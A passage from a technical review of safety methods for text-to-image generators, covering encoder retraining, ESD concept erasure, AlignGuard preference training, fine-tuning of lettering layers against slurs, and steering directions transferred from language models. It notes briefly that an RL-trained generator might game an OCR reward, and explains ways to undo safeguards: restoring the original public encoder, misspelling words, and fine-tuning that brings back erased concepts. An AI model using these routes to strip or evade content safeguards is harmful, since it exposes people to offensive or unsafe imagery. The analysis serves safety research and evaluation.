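Retraining CLIP alone has limited use because an offensive word can reach the backbone through any of a generator's encoders. It would probably do little to prevent offensive lettering in FLUX.1, where the token vectors come from T5, and it can't help DeepFloyd IF or Infinity, which don't use CLIP. Among the generators in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the remaining candidates for this approach are SDXL, which spells badly to begin with, and Stable Diffusion 3 without T5.

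Kumar and colleagues justify removing T5 by citing a report from the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 that it brings only marginal improvements. That may be less true of spelling than of pictures in general, since CLIP's training rewards the gist of a caption. The "before" scores in the encoder experiment are the same as those in the AURA test. If they come from the complete generator with all three encoders, some of the damage to harmless words is due to removing T5 and not to the safety training.

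The researchers do not report what happens when T5 is switched back on. The backbone would then receive the harmless partner from two encoders and the slur from T5, and it might draw either word or a mixture. They don't mention T5 when describing their Safe-CLIP test, so the same uncertainty applies there. If T5 was running, it passed on the original word throughout, and the test is even weaker evidence of what a retrained encoder can do.

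Retraining T5 along with CLIP would close this gap, and the twin-prompt loss does not depend on anything specific to CLIP. Generators with a single encoder, such as Qwen-Image, would be the natural place to repeat the experiment.

### Putting the original encoder back

Poppi and colleagues argue that Safe-CLIP is safer than a filter because users can't disable it just by editing the generator's code. They also note that their training produces a single set of merged weights, so someone who receives the model can't easily access the original ones.

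A retrained text encoder offers limited protection because users can replace it with the original CLIP, which is public. Safe-CLIP is designed so that the backbone works with either encoder. This makes the safe encoder easy to install, but it also means that switching back takes only a download and perhaps a line of code. Ahn and Jung's method has the same weakness, since developers install it by swapping the encoder's weights. In Stable Diffusion 3, a user could also restore T5.

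A retrained encoder therefore barely avoids Kumar and colleagues' main objection to filters. Backbone training is harder to undo in a new generator, because the developers can publish the retrained backbone and keep the original private. They can rarely do this with the encoder, which is usually a public model made by someone else. If the generator is already public, users can restore the original version of either part.

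Developers could make the swap harder by training the backbone further with the safe encoder until the backbone no longer works well with the original. That would give up the main practical advantage of encoder methods, leaving the backbone unchanged.

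## Retraining the layers that draw the image

Every encoder passes its vectors to the same backbone, so a change to the backbone can affect an offensive word whichever encoder it came through. ESD and AlignGuard (the DPO method of Liu and colleagues) retrain the backbone to prevent unsafe scenes. In their AAAI paper, Kumar and colleagues retrain only the layers that determine the lettering.

### Erasing a concept

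Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced ESD in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* as an alternative that takes less computation than retraining a generator on filtered pictures. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered pictures took 150,000 hours of processor time. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, version 2.0 still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

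ESD needs only a short description of the unwanted concept, such as "nudity". The original generator looks at a part-finished picture and estimates the noise in it twice, once with the description as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the two estimates shows how the description changes the picture. ESD then trains a copy of the generator so that, when the prompt contains the concept, its estimate matches

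ε₀(x) − η [ ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x) ].

Here x is the part-finished picture, c is the description, ε₀ is the noise estimate of the frozen original, and η sets the effect's strength. Ordinary generation adds the difference in brackets to move the picture towards the prompt, whereas ESD subtracts it so that the copy learns to move the picture away. Training takes 1,000 small updates, and it needs no outside pictures because the copy draws the part-finished pictures itself.

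ESD has two forms. ESD-x retrains the cross-attention layers and affects pictures mainly when the prompt names the concept. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for removing artists' styles. ESD-u retrains the other layers and suppresses the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, and they found it better for removing nudity. Materzyńska, Gandikota and colleagues report on a poster about the method that ESD removed more nudity than either Safe Latent Diffusion or the filtered training of Stable Diffusion 2.0.

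### ESD on a generator that can hardly write

Kumar and colleagues tested ESD-x on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It added 3.30 letter errors to offensive words and 2.10 to harmless ones, a selectivity ratio of 1.57. They call this the best trade-off among existing methods but give it little weight because the generator draws text so poorly. Even without ESD-x, the average harmless word had 3.24 wrong letters. The harmless words shown in the paper, such as "cub", "road" and "puzzle", have three to six letters, so most of a typical word was already wrong.

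The appendix to a June 2025 version of the paper gives another reason for doubt. Kumar and colleagues tried ten learning rates, which control the size of each update. The smallest was a hundredth of the one they chose and should have changed the generator very little, but it added 3.65 errors to offensive words, more than the chosen rate did. Either tiny updates did as much damage as large ones, or the scores before and after are not comparable. The selectivity ratio was also unstable, at 1.0, 1.6 and 1.1 for three neighbouring settings, so the 1.57 may be mostly chance.

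The ToxicBench experiment used the old generator because its researchers considered ESD incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which is trained by flow matching to predict the direction in which to move a noisy picture rather than the noise in it. However, *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an earlier method that applies the ESD loss to those predicted directions and also suppresses attention to the concept's tokens. Repeating the ToxicBench experiment on a generator that can spell now looks feasible.

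Retraining these layers might still go badly because offensive words have no common appearance. Pictures of nudity share visual features that retraining can remove, but pictures of slurs on signs mainly share the signs and the lettering. A generator that learns to avoid those may stop producing text altogether. Developers could instead erase slurs one at a time, but Liu and colleagues found that ESD and a similar method broke down when used to erase 723 concepts. Erasing individual slurs would also do nothing about offensive words that developers hadn't listed.

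### Preference training on pairs of pictures

DPO on text compares the probabilities of two answers. The probability of a finished picture is hard to calculate with a diffusion model, so Diffusion-DPO, the version for image generators, uses the denoising error instead. It adds noise to a picture, has the generator estimate that noise, and measures how far off the estimate is. The error tends to be small for pictures the generator is likely to draw.

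Let g(x) be the amount by which training has reduced this error on picture x, compared with a frozen copy of the original generator. For a preferred picture x⁺ and a rejected picture x⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β [ g(x⁺) − g(x⁻) ] ),

which is the formula for text with g in place of r.

AlignGuard, originally called SafetyDPO, applies this loss to pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. A language model wrote 23,690 pairs of prompts covering 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, and Liu and colleagues used 15,690 of the pairs for training. They apply the loss twice to each pair of pictures, training the generator to favour the safe picture once with the unsafe prompt and once with the safe prompt. Training with the safe prompt is meant to preserve normal behaviour. Without it, the unsafe-output rate was 16% instead of 7%, and pictures for ordinary prompts matched their captions less well.

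The training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix W fixed and learns an addition to it. The new matrix is W + BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices. Liu and colleagues used a rank of 4, so the addition to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has 8,000 numbers to train instead of a million.

One LoRA was trained for each of seven categories of unsafe content, and the seven were then merged. The LoRAs were compared on 100 unsafe prompts, and for each neuron the merged version keeps the weights of the LoRA that responded most strongly on the most prompts. Merging left unsafe-output rates of 4% to 9% in the individual categories, compared with 16% to 22% for a single LoRA trained on all of them.

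The table shows unsafe-output rates on three sets of prompts. The language model generated the CoProV2 prompts, and people wrote the other two sets.

| Generator and method | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untreated | 51% | 36% | 52% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Safe Latent Diffusion | 27% | 19% | 30% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ESD-u | 22% | 25% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% |
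| SDXL, untreated | 49% | 31% | 47% |
| SDXL, AlignGuard | 9% | 8% | 11% |

AlignGuard did best on all three sets, including the two it was not trained on. The comparison favours it somewhat. AlignGuard was trained on thousands of detailed prompts and pictures, while ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion were given only the names of the seven categories because they could not handle the full list of concepts.

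Liu and colleagues also tried to imitate chatbot refusals. The unsafe-output rate was 21% when the preferred response to an unsafe prompt was a black picture, 16% when it was the unsafe picture with a warning sign over it, and 7% when it was a matching safe picture. So DPO carried over to image generation, but refusals made poor training targets. A matching picture differs from the unsafe one mainly in the unsafe part, which probably gives the generator a clearer training signal about what to change.

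None of this work tested text inside images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can barely render text, SDXL renders it badly, and the unsafe-output rates come from scene detectors. Later work also focuses on scenes. A survey, *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025), lists DUO, another method that treats content safety as a preference problem. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to erase concepts from flow-matching models. Neither method appears to have a published result on embedded text.

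Reinforcement learning could in principle target lettering directly, using OCR to lower the reward for legible slurs and raise it for correctly spelled harmless words. But the generator might learn to draw slurs that people can read and the OCR software can't.

### Fine-tuning only the lettering layers

Kumar and colleagues' method adds LoRA weights to the attention layers that Staniszewski and colleagues had found to control the wording: layer 10 in Stable Diffusion 3, layer 17 in DeepFloyd IF, and layers 55 to 57 in SDXL. It leaves the rest of the generator unchanged.

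For each offensive training prompt, the researchers made two pictures. The generator first drew the prompt as written, for example a panda holding a sign with a slur. It then drew the same prompt with the offensive word replaced by its harmless partner, and the researchers reused some of the internal activations from the first picture. This produced a nearly identical panda with a different word on its sign.

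In training, the generator receives the offensive prompt and a noisy copy of the offensive picture, and has to produce the harmless picture. The loss is

‖ w(t) · [ f( Iₜ, t, φ(p) ) − I′ ] ‖²,

where

- p is the offensive prompt and φ(p) is the set of vectors that the frozen text encoder makes from it;
- t is the noise level, from 0 for a finished picture up to pure noise;
- Iₜ is the offensive picture with that much noise added;
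- f is the generator's prediction of the finished picture;
- I′ is the picture with the harmless word;
- w(t) is a weight that makes some noise levels count more than others.

The loss adds up the squared differences over the whole picture. But the two pictures differ only on the sign, so that is the only place where the generator has to learn something new.

Kumar and colleagues' description of w(t) contradicts their formula for it. They write that w(t) increases as t approaches 0, so that training concentrates on the stage when letters are clearest. But the formula is a bell-shaped curve over the logit of t, which is highest halfway through and falls to zero at both ends. If they used that formula, the last steps, where the letters become sharp, had very little weight in training.

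A more serious weakness is that the training uses no harmless prompts, which was also true of their earlier work on the text encoder. AlignGuard's second term addresses this problem, and Kumar and colleagues already have the data for it. Each of their training items contains an offensive prompt, a picture to avoid and a picture to prefer, which is all that DPO requires. They did not try DPO, so nobody knows whether it would have affected harmless words less.

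Training ran for 130 passes through the data. On two A100 processors, this took about 33 hours for Stable Diffusion 3, 42 for DeepFloyd IF and 45 for SDXL.

### Results on three generators

The table shows NGramLD, the number of wrong letters in the requested word, before and after training. The last column gives the CLIP-Score, a measure of how well the whole picture matches the prompt, for harmless words.

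| Generator | NGramLD, NSFW words | NGramLD, harmless words | Selectivity ratio | CLIP-Score, harmless words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.84 → 5.47 (+3.63) | 2.27 → 4.34 (+2.07) | 1.75 | 91.4 → 85.1 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1.85 → 6.57 (+4.72) | 1.67 → 5.45 (+3.78) | 1.25 | 89.6 → 81.4 |
| SDXL | 2.11 → 7.80 (+5.69) | 2.35 → 7.10 (+4.75) | 1.20 | 82.2 → 71.4 |

On Stable Diffusion 3, the method is clearly better than AURA, which had a ratio of 1.16. The method damaged offensive words more than AURA did, and harmless words slightly less. On the other two generators, the method's ratios are close to AURA's 1.16 on Stable Diffusion 3. AURA's ratio on SDXL was no better than 1.00, so the method may be a little more selective there too, but it garbled far more harmless words.

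Most of the harmless words in the paper's examples have four or five letters, so a blank sign would score 4 or 5, which is better than SDXL's average of 7.10. SDXL could average 7.10 only if it often replaced the word with a longer string of wrong letters. The June 2025 version calls the damage to harmless text on SDXL slight, which is hard to reconcile with this number.

Word length could also explain the low ratios of 1.20 and 1.25. The offensive test words are longer than the harmless ones, so a method that destroyed all lettering would still produce a ratio above 1. These two ratios are therefore weak evidence that the generator treats offensive words differently. The 1.75 on Stable Diffusion 3 is stronger evidence, though some of it may also come from length.

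Kumar and colleagues conclude that the method maintains image quality, but the CLIP-Scores fell by 6.3 to 10.8 points. Misspelling alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, since AURA's spelling errors barely changed the score. Something else in the images probably changed, even though the training modified only one layer.

The results for Stable Diffusion 3 also differ between versions of the paper. The June 2025 version reports rises of 6.90 for offensive words and 4.80 for harmless ones, a ratio of 1.44. Those figures came from the best of several random seeds, while the AAAI paper gives averages. But the two versions' results for offensive words after training differ by 2.43, and the AAAI paper reports a standard deviation of only 0.12 for that result. The choice of seed can hardly explain such a gap, so the researchers may have retrained the generator or changed the evaluation.

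These results don't include FLUX, which spelled best of the generators in the first experiments. Staniszewski and colleagues had not located the layers that draw its lettering, and the method requires locating them first.

### Fine-tuning every attention layer

To check whether the choice of layers matters, Kumar and colleagues also trained all the attention layers that receive the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3, this added only 0.49 errors to offensive words and 1.10 to harmless ones, even after more than 300 passes through the data. It added 1.97 and 2.52 on SDXL, while on DeepFloyd IF the error counts barely changed.

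The AAAI paper compares the 0.49 with the 3.63 from training layer 10 alone. The June 2025 version also reports 0.49 but gives 6.90 for layer 10, so the AAAI comparison probably mixes two evaluations. The difference is large either way, and it supports the idea that a method for lettering should leave the rest of the image unchanged.

The result is still strange, because training all the layers includes layer 10, so the generator could have learned the same change as before. Perhaps the extra layers let it memorise the 337 training words and their partners, which would not help with new words. Scores on the training words would show whether this happened, but the paper reports scores only for the test words.

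The result doesn't hold for every kind of generator. Nobody had located the layers that produce lettering in the autoregressive generator Infinity, so Kumar and colleagues trained all of its cross-attention layers. This added 5.56 errors to offensive words and 4.23 to harmless ones, a ratio of 1.31. It also lowered the CLIP-Score by 21.7 points. AURA had ratios of 1.45 to 1.67 on the same generator, though its effect on slurs was much weaker.

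### What people could still read

In Kumar and colleagues' user study, seven people with technical backgrounds each judged 300 pictures from before the training and the 300 matching pictures from after it. They marked each picture as safe or unsafe for offensive words, and the text as readable or unreadable for harmless words.

| Words in the prompt | Recognised before | Recognised after |
|---|---|---|
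| Offensive | 78.67% | 26.56% |
| Offensive, deliberately misspelled | 76.41% | 11.45% |
| Harmless | 83.43% | 55.40% |

People still recognised about a third of the offensive words they had recognised before the retraining, and the share of readable harmless words fell by a third. Kumar and colleagues call the effect on harmless prompts moderate, but it would be severe for someone who uses a generator to make posters, since nearly half of them would be unreadable. A prompt filter does not make text less readable in images from the prompts it lets through.

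The study and NGramLD both show that the method harms offensive words more. But the percentages for the two kinds of word are not strictly comparable, because participants answered different questions about each, and a slur with a few wrong letters might look safe to one person and still be readable to another. The participants were volunteers from an internal call and knew the purpose of the study.

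The biggest drop was for misspelled offensive words, none of which appeared in training. Kumar and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the method generalises to attempts to get past a filter. A simpler explanation is that a misspelled word is already harder to recognise, and a few more wrong letters may make it unrecognisable. Misspelled harmless words would have been a good control, because a similar drop would mean the generator had just become worse at unusual strings of letters.

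### Words the generator had not trained on

All the scores above come from the 100 offensive words that Kumar and colleagues kept out of training, so the method does more than memorise a list. The frozen text encoder probably gives many slurs similar vectors, and the lettering layer can learn to respond to what those vectors have in common. This would be a modest form of transfer from language, since the backbone uses what the encoder learned about the words from text or captions.

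The experiment can't distinguish a generator that recognises offensive words from one that follows a cruder rule, such as garbling any long or rare word. The harmless test words are short and common, so a generator following the cruder rule would seem to recognise offensive words. The matched partner words would be a fairer test because they average 1.96 tokens, which is closer to the length of the slurs. The ideal test would also include rare but innocent words, such as surnames and place names, which a user might well want on a sign.

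The training target also works poorly for slurs that were not in the training data, because the generator cannot predict which harmless word GPT-4 would have paired with them. When several answers are possible, the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is their average, and the average of several words is illegible. This may be why the treated generator mostly produces unreadable lettering, although every picture it trained on had a legible harmless word. Using the same target for all slurs, such as a blank sign, would avoid this problem and, unlike the black pictures in AlignGuard, would leave the rest of the scene intact.

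Training may also differ from use. The noisy pictures in training always contain the offensive word. In use, a successful early step starts a picture without the word, and the later steps have to finish a picture unlike any they trained on. Training on both pictures in each pair would be an easy way to test whether this matters.

### Whether later fine-tuning undoes the change

People often fine-tune open generators for innocent reasons, such as adding their own pet or a favourite style, and *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) warned that suppressed concepts can re-emerge when they do. This contradicts the earlier claim by Gandikota and colleagues that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

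In November 2026, Li, Xiong and colleagues measured the effect in *Erased but Recoverable* by erasing a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuning the generator for 200 steps on four photographs of a dog. The table shows how often prompts for the erased concept still produced it. Of the erasure methods, UCE edits the attention weights with a formula, Co-Erasing learns from pictures as well as text, and ResAlign is designed to survive later fine-tuning.

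| Erasure method | Nudity, before and after the dog photographs | Guns, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% → 50% | 2% → 24% |
| UCE | 28% → 54% | 8% → 10% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% → 30% | 0% → 14% |
| ResAlign | 12% → 14% | 4% → 8% |

Co-Erasing at first seemed to remove almost everything it was meant to, but four harmless photographs were enough to restore part of it. ResAlign held up much better, so this weakness can be reduced.

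Li and colleagues attribute the recovery to certain attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer. Some heads hardly change when people fine-tune an ordinary generator, and in an erased generator the same heads tend to drift back towards their original behaviour. Their method, SHACE, therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and makes its edits elsewhere. After fine-tuning on the dog, the rate for guns rose from 0% to 34% with no heads protected, and from 0% to 6% with SHACE.

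The protection works, but it is less certain why. When Li and colleagues instead protected 30 random heads or the 30 least stable heads, the rate after fine-tuning was 4% in both cases. Protecting the stable heads worked better only on prompts designed to recover the concept. Protecting some of the heads may therefore matter more than which ones are protected. SHACE is also not guaranteed to stop someone who deliberately retrains a generator on the erased content.

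These tests all concern scenes, and none of them includes AlignGuard or Kumar and colleagues' method. Safety training for lettering could be more fragile. Kumar and colleagues' method changes a single layer in Stable Diffusion 3, and any later fine-tuning on pictures with text is likely to change the same layer. That fine-tuning would train the model to copy words accurately, the ability that the safety training weakened.

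Users would also have a good reason to fine-tune the generator. Only 55% of harmless words are readable, so a designer might train it on ordinary posters to repair its spelling. If much of the damage to slurs and to harmless words has the same cause, as the low selectivity ratios suggest, this training could make slurs readable again too. Kumar and colleagues could check this by fine-tuning their treated generator on harmless signs and running ToxicBench again.

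## Carrying a safety direction from a language model to an image generator

Developers could skip retraining an image generator if they could transfer safety to it from a language model. The easiest way to try this is to use a chat model as the generator's text encoder. Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL this way, and Z-Image-Turbo uses Qwen3. But in tests by Poppi and colleagues, these two generators were no safer than the two FLUX models, which use CLIP and T5.

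A chat model refuses by writing an answer, but it doesn't write one when it is used inside an image generator. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) shows the template that surrounds the user's prompt. The template asks for a detailed description of the image and ends where the answer would begin. Qwen2.5-VL processes the template and prompt in a single pass and sends its last-layer activations to the backbone. *Analysis-by-Proxy* (2026) describes the same single pass in the image-editing version of Qwen-Image.

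Those activations may still contain a trace of a coming refusal. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* measures a model's tendency to refuse at this same point, the last token before the answer. But the trace can change the image only if the backbone has learned to respond to it. The backbone learned from images paired with captions that describe them, and nothing in that training would teach it to produce a blank image in response to certain activations.

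Letting the encoder write its answer first might not help much either. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) describes a variant of Qwen-Image in which the encoder reads a page of visual instructions, writes out some reasoning, and passes the activations for both to the backbone. The backbone drew mainly on the activations for the page. A written refusal might have as little influence as the reasoning did, although the result could differ for ordinary text prompts.

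The generators' training confounds the comparison between the two kinds of encoder. The developers of Qwen-Image and Z-Image filtered NSFW pictures out of their training data, which should reduce unsafe output whatever the encoder. But the technical report *Z-Image* (2025) also describes later training that rewards pictures for containing everything the prompt specifies, and a DPO stage that favours correct lettering and object counts. Neither targets safety, and a generator that follows prompts more closely will also follow unsafe prompts more closely.

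Generators with the older encoders also differ widely. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same two detectors on prompts from the same benchmark, I2P. They found unsafe-output rates of 24.7% for FLUX.1 Dev and 45.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, both of which use CLIP and T5. So using a chat model as the encoder is clearly not enough to make a generator safe, but it might help a little. Testing this would require training the same backbone twice, once with a language model before its safety training and once with the same model afterward.

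### Moving a direction between models

Poppi and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on Safe-CLIP, tried to use what a language model has learned more deliberately. They translated a steering direction from a language model (the source) to an image generator's text encoder (the target). The sources were Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B.

The source first reads 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts from the dataset that Chrabąszcz and colleagues built. In one pair, a man lies still on a city pavement at night in the safe version, and a bloodied corpse lies there in the unsafe one. For each prompt, the researchers average the last layer's activations over all tokens to get a single vector. If s(x⁺) is the vector for a safe prompt and s(x⁻) the vector for its unsafe partner, the safety direction is the average difference over the N pairs:

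v = (1/N) Σ [ s(xᵢ⁺) − s(xᵢ⁻) ].

The setting and style are the same in both prompts, so they largely cancel out, and v mostly represents the change from unsafe to safe.

This vector has no meaning in another model, whose activations may have a different number of entries, arranged differently. The researchers therefore run both models on only harmless texts, 27,000 in all, from Wikipedia and photo captions. They subtract each model's average vector from its vectors, then fit a map M that turns the source's vector for a text into an approximation of the target's vector for the same text.

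They tried three kinds of map. The most rigid, which they call SVD after the matrix calculation behind it, can rotate vectors but not stretch them. Ridge regression can also stretch them. It chooses the matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖ W s(a) − t(a) ‖² + λ ‖W‖²,

where the sum runs over the harmless texts a, t(a) is the target's vector for a text, and λ sets the penalty for large entries in W. The third map is a small neural network, which did no better overall than ridge regression.

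Any of these maps may shorten or lengthen a direction arbitrarily, so the researchers keep only the orientation of the translated vector and set its length separately:

w = β ‖v‖ · M(v) / ‖M(v)‖.

Here β is the typical length of the harmless texts' vectors in the target divided by their typical length in the source. If the target's vectors are twice as long and v has a length of 3, then w has a length of 6. Without this scaling, the steering was weaker and less consistent.

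Finally, while the generator runs, they add αw to the encoder's vector for every token of the prompt, where α sets the strength. They use α = 3 for Z-Image-Turbo and α = 5 for the other generators. In the two FLUX models they steer only T5, so the generator still receives CLIP's summary of the original prompt. The method doesn't check whether a prompt is unsafe, so it steers harmless prompts in the same way.

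### Results on four generators

The table shows the unsafe-output rate on I2P, followed by the FID for harmless captions. A higher FID means worse pictures. The "own direction" comes from running the safe and unsafe pairs through the generator's own encoder, and both transferred directions come from Llama.

| Generator | Untreated | Own direction | Transferred, SVD | Transferred, ridge | Random vector |
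|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 30.7% / 29.2 | 8.5% / 35.3 | 3.8% / 34.4 | 11.0% / 35.5 | 28.1% / 31.8 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 28.6% / 34.5 | 9.6% / 43.5 | 3.5% / 49.1 | 12.4% / 42.4 | 29.9% / 36.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% / 31.5 | 16.3% / 34.6 | 8.7% / 43.1 | 17.1% / 33.9 | 22.2% / 42.1 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% / 31.7 | 9.1% / 42.1 | 0.2% / 73.5 | 10.5% / 42.2 | 17.1% / 45.8 |

On FLUX.1 Schnell, the SVD direction from Llama left fewer unsafe pictures than T5's own direction, with slightly less damage to image quality. Other vectors can therefore do better than T5's own direction, which is only an average difference, although Poppi and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on what steering can achieve. The SVD direction's advantage may not be reliable, because on a second set of 1,000 prompts it left 7.6% of pictures unsafe, compared with 4.0% for T5's own direction.

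The ridge results are less dramatic but are better evidence of transfer. On all four generators, the ridge direction came within three percentage points of the unsafe-output rate of the encoder's own direction, with almost the same FID. A map fitted only to harmless texts therefore seems to recover nearly the same direction that researchers would find by running unsafe prompts through the encoder itself. Results with Mistral were similar, while Qwen3.5 was somewhat less effective on the FLUX models.

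Larger source models did not give stronger directions. The direction from a 70-billion-parameter Llama left more unsafe pictures than the one from the 8-billion version, but it kept pictures closer to their prompts. Directions from two sizes of Qwen3.5 performed about the same.

### How much of the effect is disruption

The 0.2% on Z-Image-Turbo is the lowest rate in the table, but the FID more than doubled, from 31.7 to 73.5. The FID is measured on pictures generated from harmless captions, so the steering badly damaged pictures that needed no correction. A picture that no longer shows what the prompt described is also less likely to show anything unsafe.

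The random vector indicates how large this effect can be. It barely changed the rates on the FLUX models, but it lowered Qwen-Image's from 38.4% to 22.2% and Z-Image-Turbo's from 30.4% to 17.1%. On Qwen-Image, the SVD direction damaged picture quality about as much as the random vector did, so general disruption could account for more than half of the SVD direction's effect.

The ridge result on Qwen-Image is harder to explain by disruption. The ridge direction left fewer unsafe pictures than the random vector (17.1% compared with 22.2%) and raised the FID by less (2.4 points compared with 10.6). On Z-Image-Turbo the two did similar damage, so the ridge direction's 6.6-point advantage over the random vector is a better guide to its specific effect than the full 19.9-point drop in unsafe pictures.

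A test on the video generator Wan2.2 also suggests that the vector's direction matters. With the SVD direction from Llama, the unsafe-output rate was about 7% when the researchers added the vector at strength 5, and about 75% when they subtracted it at strength 3. If the vector only disrupted generation, the rate should fall in both cases.

### Safety training or ordinary meaning

Poppi and colleagues conclude that models share safety representations, but this doesn't mean that the effects of safety training moved from one model to another. They do not say whether their source models were chat versions or base models, which have had no safety training. The direction could reflect the meanings of words such as "corpse", which a model has to learn in order to predict text.

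Their results support this explanation. T5 never learned to refuse, yet its own direction reduced the unsafe-output rate on FLUX.1 Schnell to 8.5%. A cruder vector, made by encoding the names of the dataset's six harm categories, roughly halved the original rate, to 14.9%.

The same procedure works on concepts that have little to do with safety training. The researchers built directions for eight public figures and twelve brands, using 50 pairs of captions for each, such as a caption about shoes and the same caption about Adidas shoes. In the published images, the transferred direction removes the person or brand and keeps most of the scene. The researchers give no success rates, but the examples suggest the method can suppress many concepts that a pair of captions can isolate.

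Research on refusals also separates recognising harm from refusing. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that adding one vector to a chat model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and that removing the vector's direction disables refusals. It also found that this direction already separates harmful from harmless prompts in base models, so safety training may mostly connect an existing distinction to a new response. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies two directions, one that makes a model judge harmless instructions as harmful when it is pushed along it, and another that tends to produce a refusal without changing its judgement of harm.

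Poppi and colleagues' direction is probably much closer to harmfulness than to refusal. They compare what the prompts describe, not how the model responds, and average over the whole prompt instead of measuring where an answer would begin. They also use the last layer, and *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1-8B differ most in the late layers. A direct test would be to compute v in the base and chat versions of the same model. If both steered a generator equally well, safety training would have contributed nothing.

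### Learning the shift inside each model

Another option is to transfer only the steering method and learn a new shift in every model. Rodríguez and colleagues did this with Activation Transport (AcT). For each neuron, AcT collects the values it takes on unwanted examples and on wanted ones, sorts both lists, and pairs the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. It then fits a straight line through the pairs:

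T(a) = ωa + b.

T(a) is the plain addition that Poppi and colleagues use when ω = 1, and it is AURA when b = 0 and ω is set by how well the neuron detects toxicity. A strength setting between 0 and 1 controls the mix of T(a) and the neuron's original value.

In language models, AcT reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.56% on Gemma 2-2B and from 5.80% to 1.35% on Llama 3-8B. AURA reduced it to 2.12% and 1.90%, respectively. AcT lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than two points. Addition alone reduced toxicity about as much as addition with scaling.

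For image generators, the researchers learned new shifts from pairs of captions with and without a style or an object. In SDXL, the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the chosen style rose from about 12% to 95%. AcT also removed pink elephants that appeared when a prompt said there should be none. The researchers left AURA out of these tests because it produced noisy images, which is consistent with its poor results on lettering.

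When Chrabąszcz and colleagues applied AcT to unsafe scenes, it removed most of them by ruining the pictures. Their alternative, Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT), replaces the straight line with a small neural network T and adds a gate:

z′ = z + α · C(z̄) · ( T(z̄) − z̄ ).

Here z is the activation at one position in a layer, and z̄ is the average over all positions. C is 1 when z̄ lies in the region where unsafe prompts usually fall. Otherwise, C is 0 and the activation is unchanged. Training moves unsafe activations towards those of their safe partners, and an optional second term penalises any change to activations that are already safe. Safe-CLIP's preservation term has the same purpose.

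The table gives the best setting for each method, with CLIP scores for harmless captions.

| Method | Z-Image: unsafe rate / CLIP score | Infinity: unsafe rate / CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% / 0.35 | 31.7% / 0.33 |
| Plain addition | 9.6% / 0.34 | 12.2% / 0.32 |
| AcT | 2.6% / 0.22 | 2.6% / 0.16 |
| CAT | 7.0% / 0.33 | 4.8% / 0.32 |

Without a gate, AcT brought Infinity's unsafe-output rate to zero, but the CLIP score was 0.07 and the pictures were essentially noise. An unsafe-output rate is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how the method affects harmless pictures.

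Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that a single straight direction cannot solve the problem. Their evidence is stronger on Infinity than on Z-Image. They tested on 230 of their 2,300 pairs, so CAT's advantage over plain addition on Z-Image is only about six pictures (16 unsafe against 22). It is also unclear whether the gate helps, because CAT's best result on Z-Image used no gate, and its best result on Infinity used an older, simpler gate than the ones they propose. They measured safety only with ShieldGemma, which missed most of the gory and sexual pictures in the October 2026 comparison of moderation tools.

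They also steered the text encoder and the backbone separately. On Infinity, neither worked well alone. On Z-Image, the unsafe-output rate was 2.2% when they steered only the encoder, 7.0% when they steered both, and 35.7% when they steered only the backbone. The paper calls the benefit of encoder steering marginal, which fits its results for Infinity but contradicts those for Z-Image. The Z-Image results support Poppi and colleagues' decision to leave the backbone alone, at least for this generator.

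Xue and colleagues argue that a direction that works in the encoder may no longer be enough once the backbone has tied a harmful idea to part of the picture. Their method, SafeDIG, compares several depths of the generator before choosing where to intervene, and it reduced FLUX.1 Dev's unsafe-output rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. Poppi and colleagues lowered the rate from 28.6% to 9.6% on the same generator using T5's own direction, so there is little sign that steering only the encoder is weaker. However, the two experiments used different settings, and only Xue and colleagues tested whether safety learned on some kinds of content extends to another.

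### What steering might do to lettering

None of these studies measured text inside the generated images. NudeNet and Q16 classify only the scene, and the prompt pairs also describe scenes. The hate category covers racism, hate symbols and stereotypes, and its published example adds a symbol to a tattoo, so the direction is based on little information about insults written on signs.

Poppi and colleagues add the same vector to every token, which may also leave the lettering unchanged. In plain cross-attention, this raises or lowers all of a patch's match scores by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change. The patch on the panda's sign would still take most of its information from the offensive word, with a constant added. That constant could make the whole scene milder without changing the spelling. The four image generators use joint attention, where the cancellation is only approximate,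 so the experiment is still needed to find out whether the lettering changes.

CAT's gate depends on an average over all positions, so one offensive word in an otherwise harmless prompt may change the average too little to open the gate. Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can miss unsafe features confined to one place.

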